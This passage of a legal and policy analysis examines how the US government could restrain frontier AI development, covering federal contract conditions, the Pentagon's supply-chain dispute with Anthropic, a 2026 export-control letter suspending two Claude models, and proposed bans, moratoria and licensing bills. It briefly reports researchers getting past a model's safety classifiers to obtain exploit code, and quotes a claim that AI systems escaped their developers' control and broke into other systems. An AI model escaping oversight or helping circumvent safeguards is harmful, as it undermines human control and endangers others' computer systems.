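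Section 606(c) would be of little use against AI training. Apart from radio stations, it covers devices that emit radio waves, as computer chips do, but only if they could serve as navigational aids from more than five miles away. The next subsection lets the president close wire communications during a war or under threat of one. The president might use that power to cut a data center off from its customers, which would stop sales, but the machines inside could go on training unless the run was spread over several linked sites. Developers would object that Congress wrote these provisions for radio and telephone networks, and that shutting off a service people use to read and write violates freedom of speech. The Institute for Law & AI places section 606(c) among its less promising options.

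### Conditions on federal contracts

The government can also attach conditions to its purchases, even without an emergency. A 1949 law lets the president set policies to make federal purchasing economical and efficient, and he could in principle refuse to buy from any company that trains models above a compute threshold.

Purchasing conditions are fairly safe legally when they apply to the product itself. In July 2025, Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of political neutrality. Conditions on the rest of a contractor's business are riskier. When Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated in 2021, courts blocked the rule in much of the country because it had too little to do with efficient purchasing. A limit on training would face the same objection, because a company's next model has no obvious effect on the price or quality of the one it already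 sells to the government.

A company can also decline a federal contract. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, when the company's annual revenue was already in the billions. A developer is unlikely to give up its next model to keep a customer that small. Federal money would matter more if it paid for a large share of the industry's data centers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

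The main recent test of these powers began as a disagreement over contract terms. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include the words "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA).

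Hegseth asked for AI with fewer restrictions and did not ask Anthropic to slow down. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any limits, citing national security. The dispute therefore tests how much pressure an administration can put on an AI developer, but it is only indirect evidence about restraint.

Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, thought the DPA threat might mean one of two demands. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the contract terms, it could argue that it was buying the same product on new conditions. Anthropic would reply that it had never offered Claude to anyone without those terms. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, that would be closer to demanding a new product, which the DPA does not clearly allow. Retraining would also raise the question of whether a company's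 training choices are a form of speech. But Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior.

Anthropic refused on February 26 despite the threat, and Hegseth switched from trying to force the company to supply its model to excluding it. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3 Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies from countries the government regards as adversaries. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the government was contradicting itself by calling the company a security risk while threatening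 to use a law that presumes its product is essential.

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, so the dispute went to two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Section 3252 of the military code covers the Pentagon's own national security systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in a federal court in California, which temporarily blocked it in late March. Section 4713 of the procurement code comes from a 2018 supply-chain security law that agencies have rarely used. Challenges to designations under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which on April 8 refused to suspend the second designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

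The two courts then reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the first designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim." On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk.

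Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if it disliked the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a strong point against the label, since ordinary purchasing rules would have let the department choose another supplier. The Pentagon's case is that it needs to know a critical system will work when needed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty seems a good reason to drop the supplier, but a weaker reason to stop its other business.

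On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no sign of hostility or bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The September ruling stands unless the full court grants the request, which was still undecided on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

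The designation that survived restricts where Claude can be used but does not stop Anthropic from training models. Hegseth had also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and that ban could have stopped training. Amazon and Google are defense contractors, and they supply much of the computing power Anthropic uses for training. If the ban had taken full effect, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest customers. A future administration could try a similar ban against a developer that ignored a limit on training, and it might work within weeks.

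Such a ban would have a poor chance in court. The surviving designation concerns the Pentagon's own information systems, including those its contractors run for it, and that reasoning does not obviously extend to a contractor's private customers. The 2018 law also concerns risks such as sabotage, spying and tampering. An administration could perhaps argue that a model its developer cannot fully control poses a risk of that kind to government computers, but it would have much more trouble arguing this about a model that the developer has not finished training and the government has no plans to buy.

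## Export controls and the June 2026 order against two AI models

Export controls gave the government a much faster way to act against Anthropic than the powers the Pentagon had tried. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night. Lutnick needed neither a court order nor a new law. The letter restricted who could use finished models but did not limit the training of new ones.

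### How export controls reach software

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules. In these rules, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as blueprints for a jet engine.

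BIS normally works from a public list of the items that need an export license and the countries the requirement applies to. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced AI models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted those whose weights were widely available. (100,000 chips each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that threshold in about 29 days.) The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. So in early June 2026 the government was not enforcing any export control on AI models.

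An "is informed" letter lets BIS act without changing the list. The bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a specific activity, and the requirement takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and a public rule often follows.

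Export controls also apply inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule covers engineers on work visas but not permanent residents, so an AI developer could need a license before letting an engineer on a work visa handle a controlled model's weights.

The rules exempt software and technology that the owner has published. The controls therefore cover a company that keeps its model's weights secret but largely exempt one that lets anyone download them, even though nobody can recall weights once they are public.

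### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

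Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, then found a way around the safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that an administration official told reporters the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

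Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday. It required a license before the company could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could legally have kept serving American customers, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

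The government never published the letter, although reporters had copies within days. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but did not give the facts behind that judgment. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass was serious enough to make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

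Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up minor flaws that were already known. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all developers from releasing new models. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

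Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that even its own small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it named models that others could test, and the government published no evidence against the result. If Anthropic is right, blocking this bypass denied China very little.

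The government may have been more worried about the next bypass. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It had also conceded that someone would probably eventually find a way past all of Fable 5's safeguards. An official who believed both statements could reasonably want more time, even if the Amazon report was weak evidence. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. More than 80 other cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic and asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

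### The settlement

Anthropic chose to negotiate, and its technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. It also allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees to use the model again. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to look for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing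 power for joint research. It had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often.

Most of these commitments expanded work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, and none limited the size of its next model or when it could begin training. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and an open dispute with the government could have spoiled the sale. Private ownership therefore probably made the company quicker to settle in this case.

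The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received one. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter to Anthropic created the compulsory approval system that the president's executive order on AI had disclaimed earlier that month. That seems to describe those weeks accurately, and a company in OpenAI's position had good reason to treat a request as an order.

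### Whether the order would have survived in court

No court ruled on the letter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority under the statute. It dropped the case after access was restored, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

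Lawyers who studied the order mostly doubted its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026) was the most favorable. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he called the legal basis plausible, but thought it depended on exactly what the government was controlling. A model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect foreign employees. The government could also try to control particular answers, since code for breaking into a computer might count as information needed to use a restricted hacking tool. This theory does not fit Lutnick's letter well, because he restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such tool.

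The order mainly restricted the use of a running model, and the government's case was weakest on this point. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the authority to control it.

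The government could reply that access lets a foreign rival copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with recovering source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. The comparison is good, but the government could have cited Anthropic's frequent complaints that Chinese developers distill its models.

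Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, to restrict every foreigner. It is hard to see how a Canadian employee of a legal software company fits that regulation. His other authority was the 2018 act's section on emerging technologies, which the department had never used before, according to an expert quoted in Dawn. The section does mention telling a company that it needs a license as one form of interim control, which helps the government. But Congress also required agencies to consult one another and notify the public when they identify such a technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had met these requirements.

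Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have been able to use the exemption for published software. This argument seems weaker, since Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 without letting anyone download it. The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary law on suing federal agencies, so challengers would probably have had to prove that Lutnick acted outside his powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than proving that he acted unreasonably.

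A court would probably have struck down the worldwide ban on access. It might well have upheld an order limited to the weights, and perhaps one limited to users in China and Russia. But Anthropic obeyed the controls within hours and they lasted only 18 days, so even an unlawful order can have most of its effect before a court reviews it.

### The effect on research and training

Some observers saw the order as a slowdown of AI development. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the pause AI safety experts had long asked for might finally have happened. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, speculated that people worried about human extinction might welcome the order as a slowdown.

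There is little evidence that the order slowed development. Under the letter, Anthropic could still train a larger model, run experiments and let American employees use Mythos 5 in their research. For two weeks its foreign employees, a large part of the staff, could not use the two restricted models without a license, though they could still work on other models. Rozenshtein noted that these employees might include the people needed to fix the safeguards. The talks and the new classifier must also have taken up some researchers' time. Neither of Anthropic's public accounts mentions a delayed training run, and any delay probably lasted only days or weeks.

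### Extending the order to every developer

The Commerce Department could send the same letter to each leading American developer in an afternoon, and it could also publish a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security might place models above some technical threshold in a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. The effect on training would depend on which activity required the license.

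| Activity that needs a license | People affected | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign use of a running model | Customers abroad and foreign nationals in the United States | Indirect, through lost sales |
| Giving foreign nationals the weights | Foreign researchers and engineers | Slower work where many staff are foreign |
| Sending weights or chips abroad | Developers with foreign data centers | Blocks training overseas |
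| Training in the United States by American staff | Nobody, because nothing is exported | None |

A second license requirement on foreign use would probably do less damage than the first. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide because it had no time to sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to work out which of their users were foreign nationals, in case the government restricted more models. Once developers can check nationality, they would lose their foreign customers under the same order but could still sell in the American market.

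Losing foreign sales for several years would still hurt a company, which might cancel a training run if it doubted it could sell the resulting model. But it could also keep the model to itself and use it to speed up its own research. Controlling only the release of models could therefore leave the most capable ones in use inside companies, where outsiders know least about them.

Controls on foreign staff would affect training more directly. If every foreign researcher needed a license to work with the weights of a large model, and BIS granted few, some projects would lose much of their team. Developers would reorganize so that Americans handled the weights, and some of the excluded researchers would leave the country. The slowdown would be uneven, since a company with mostly American staff could carry on almost as before.

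A court would also ask whether the purpose fits the statute. In the 2018 act, Congress declared that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology. An administration that used export licenses to hold back all American developers would contradict that aim, and it would have to defend the policy for years, not 18 days. Companies that settled quickly over one product might also fight harder against a policy that threatened their future.

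Foreign customers would look for other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning or any remedy under their contracts. They recommend that such countries keep models with downloadable weights in reserve. Chinese companies now lead in making these models, so a long American export control could move sales and investment to Chinese developers, much as the encryption controls of the 1990s helped foreign software companies.

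Export controls would be more useful to support a domestic limit on training, which Congress would have to pass. If Congress capped the size of training runs in the United States, a developer might try to move its chips, weights or methods to a data center abroad. BIS could require a license for each of those transfers, which would stay close to the law's ordinary purpose.

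## Writing a law that limits frontier AI development

Members of Congress have drafted several bills to limit frontier AI. The broadest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on September 23, 2026. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Anyone drafting such a law must decide what it restricts, who must obey it, whether it bans an activity or requires permission for it, who makes the decisions, and how to punish violations.

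### Limiting the computation used in training

A compute threshold is probably the easiest limit to write, because a developer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it. For the models behind today's chatbots, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and about four more operations are needed to work out how to correct the model.

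Training a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters on 20 trillion (2 × 10¹³) tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would barely cover this model, and the developer could get below the threshold in several ways.

| Design | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
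| Less data | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Smaller model | 800 billion | 20 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Sparse model | 100 billion out of 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

Cutting the training data or the model's size by a fifth would reduce its capability only slightly. A sparse model sends each token through only part of the network, so it can store as much as the original while using a tenth of the computation. It would usually be somewhat weaker than the original but much stronger than an ordinary model with 100 billion parameters.

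The company could also improve the model after the main run, such as by training it further on practice problems. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, closes this gap by counting later training toward the total. Other gaps are harder to close. A developer can use distillation to get a capable small model from a larger one, or let a finished model work longer on each task, which involves no training.

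Better methods also weaken a fixed threshold over time. Suppose researchers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a run just under 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that once took 8 × 10²⁶. To keep the permitted ability constant, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 1.25 × 10²⁵, which many more companies could reach. A fixed threshold would still slow development, because companies that obeyed it would gain from better methods but not from larger runs. But the law should let an agency lower the threshold without going back to Congress.

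The Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That is a twelfth of the computation used by the training run in the example, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would pass it in about three days. Researchers generally think GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was already above this threshold. The pause would therefore cover almost everything the leading developers do. If it also covered retraining existing models, it could stop a company from fixing a dangerous flaw, so the law would need an exception for repairs.

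### Defining a dangerous capability

The bill's permanent ban depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model that same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, Astra arguably already met the sponsors' definition of superintelligence. The bill they introduced three weeks later covers only systems that outperform people in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

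However, the bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes deceiving people, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying the system's own functions.

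Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI." It also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A doubling may not count as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automating research at any speed.

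The objection seems right about the wording. The sponsors could reply that they mean to cover existing models because those models are already dangerous. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in a September statement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted their AI had escaped their control and broken into other companies' systems. Under the sponsors' plan, a new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to retrain a model and keep it. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. This may reassure makers of specialized medical systems, but it doesn't help a company whose main product is a general-purpose model.

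Congress could make the definition more workable by replacing "could lead to" with results on specified tests, such as the share of AI research tasks that a model completes without help, and letting an agency update the tests. It could also set a date by which companies must bring existing models into compliance, as it did for white phosphorus matches.

Another drawback of a law based on capabilities is that developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so they can't be sure beforehand whether a training run is legal. A drafter could combine compute and capability limits by requiring tests at intervals during any run above a compute threshold and using the results to decide whether the run may continue.

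In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. But according to Reason, that bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrower bill would have to distinguish an engineer who uses AI to write code from a system that develops its own successor, and the leading companies now work somewhere between the two.

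### Restricting release

A law could regulate only the release of models and leave training alone. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the bill, developers could not deploy an advanced system without going through a Department of Energy testing program, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation, summarizes the bill's definition of "deploy" as giving anyone access outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore train a more capable model and use it for its own research without breaking the law. Sanders and Casar avoid this gap by also covering internal use.

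The European Union can already legally take a model off the market. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. If an evaluation gives the Commission serious and substantiated concerns, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, or order its withdrawal or recall. The maximum fine for refusing is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

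This gives the Commission a much firmer legal basis than Lutnick had when he restricted Anthropic's models, because European legislators wrote the power for AI models and set out when the Commission may use it. But the AI Act exempts most research and development before a model reaches the market. An American developer could train a model in Texas and use it inside the company without the Commission's approval. The Commission can't forbid the training run, but it can make a larger model less profitable by closing the European market to it.

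### Restricting data centers

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers from the day it became law. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid, so an owner could not avoid the moratorium by claiming that the building had another purpose.

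The bill would not stop a training run in a finished data center. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a 20-megawatt site could power about 14,000 chips. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 20 days and 10²⁶ in less than seven months. The largest developers have far bigger sites. They would lose their planned growth, and because the bill also covers upgrades, they probably could not replace old chips with faster ones. The slowdown would therefore start small and grow each year.

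Inspectors could check compliance with this moratorium more easily than with a limit on training, because construction sites are hard to hide. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, though the bill provides no fines or prison terms.

The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. Under those laws, the government would have to approve AI products before release, which fits the aim of slowing dangerous development. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors wanted time to put such safeguards in place. But new data centers would also have to create union jobs, avoid raising electricity bills and have the consent of local communities. These conditions could win over unions and neighbors who care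 little about superintelligence. They could also keep the moratorium in force after Congress had dealt with the danger, if members still disagreed about electricity prices.

The bill would also ban exports of computer hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which is now nearly every country. The ban would make it harder for American companies to move their projects abroad, but chipmakers would lose most of their foreign AI sales and would lobby against it.

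### Who has to obey

The Sanders-Casar bill applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a forbidden system. Covering funding would be effective, because a frontier training run needs outside money and banks are usually cautious about criminal liability. Covering possession is more awkward, because anyone can download the weights of many capable Chinese models, and some of those models can probably find ways to break into computers. An American business that runs one on its own machines, or a student with a copy, would seem to be breaking the law. Drafters could avoid this by limiting the possession rule to people with the means to train or run such models at scale.

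California and New York place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That threshold spares universities and small companies, but it would be a poor test in a law limiting training, because a new company can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it has sold anything.

### A ban, a moratorium or a license

A permanent ban ends a line of business, a moratorium delays it, and licensing lets it continue if the company can satisfy a regulator, so companies have less reason to fight licensing. In October 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry were among those who called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Although they called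 it a ban, it would legally be a moratorium with a demanding condition.

Sanders and Casar use all three forms. They would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced AI immediately, and later replace the pause with licensing under a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a federal charter, and would have to submit plans before starting development and get the department's approval before releasing a model to the public. The requirement to submit plans matters most for restraint, because a company applying to release a model has already paid for it and built it.

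A licensing law also has to settle who bears the burden of proof. If the department must show that a model is dangerous, a company can proceed whenever the evidence is unclear, as it often is with frontier AI. If the company must show that the model is safe, nobody may be able to get a license, since no accepted method exists for proving this about a general-purpose model. A fairly strict compromise would require passing results on specified tests and treat an application as refused if the department missed its deadline. Licensing would tend to protect large developers, since they could afford the paperwork more easily than new competitors could.

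Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could therefore extend the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, and a president who disliked the pause could end it early by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules. The bill's advisory board of experts could object but apparently could not stop the president. The TikTok law had the same weakness. Congress could reduce the risk by writing minimum standards into the statute and letting state attorneys general sue violators.

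Other bills would create smaller regulators or use existing ones. A 2024 bill from U.S. senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favorable analysis from a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, points out that the department could even recommend nationalization.

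The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order emergency action against a model that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Congress could grant this power without first agreeing on what superintelligence is. But the department would use it against a model that already existed, perhaps after the model had done damage.

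### Penalties

Individuals who broke the Sanders-Casar law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors call this similar to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but Congress has made nuclear law much stricter since 1946, and knowingly helping to develop an atomic weapon now carries a prison sentence of at least 25 years.

The bigger difference is what a defendant must have known. The AI bill covers reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, according to Reason. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk. Nobody builds an atomic bomb by accident, but a developer might train a model for office work and find that it had a forbidden ability. The company's own published warnings could count against it, as they could under the Atomic Energy Act. A recklessness standard would probably make engineers very cautious, but might also discourage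 companies from writing down their concerns.

Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." According to MeriTalk, a government technology news service, this would dissolve a company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business. Most American companies have state charters, so the bill's federal charter would give the new department one it could revoke itself. Congress created a similar power in 1992 over national banks convicted of money laundering, but regulators have been reluctant to use it against large banks.

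The threat of dissolution is credible against a company that only develops AI, but much less so against Alphabet, since few presidents would close Google's search engine and email service over one training run. Competitors could also acquire a dissolved developer's chips and hire its staff unless the law prevented this. A daily fine based on revenue, together with a court order to stop the run, might deter large companies better because they would expect the government to impose both.

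### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have the strongest state laws on frontier AI, and none of them limits training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require similar plans and reports from January 1, 2027. A version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

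Under these laws a developer has to describe how it handles danger and then do what it has described. It doesn't need permission to train a larger model, and it can largely choose the level of risk at which its plan requires it to stop. The fines are also small compared with the cost of training. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which would cover five hours of a large training run using 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour.

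These laws could still help with restraint later, because they make companies put their safety promises on record and give regulators information that a federal limit would need. A state that went further and restricted training would risk driving developers elsewhere, much as states once feared losing their match factories. It might also provoke Congress to override state AI laws. Republicans tried to do this in November 2025 by adding a provision to the annual defense bill (Institute for Law & AI, *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, 2025), but the attempt failed.

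### Prospects in Congress

The Sanders-Casar bill has little chance of passing soon in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on far weaker rules, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends, the sponsors would have to introduce it again in January 2027. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and that the United States would keep its lead over China. Sanders's data center bill faces the same difficulty because the administration supports rapid construction, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*.

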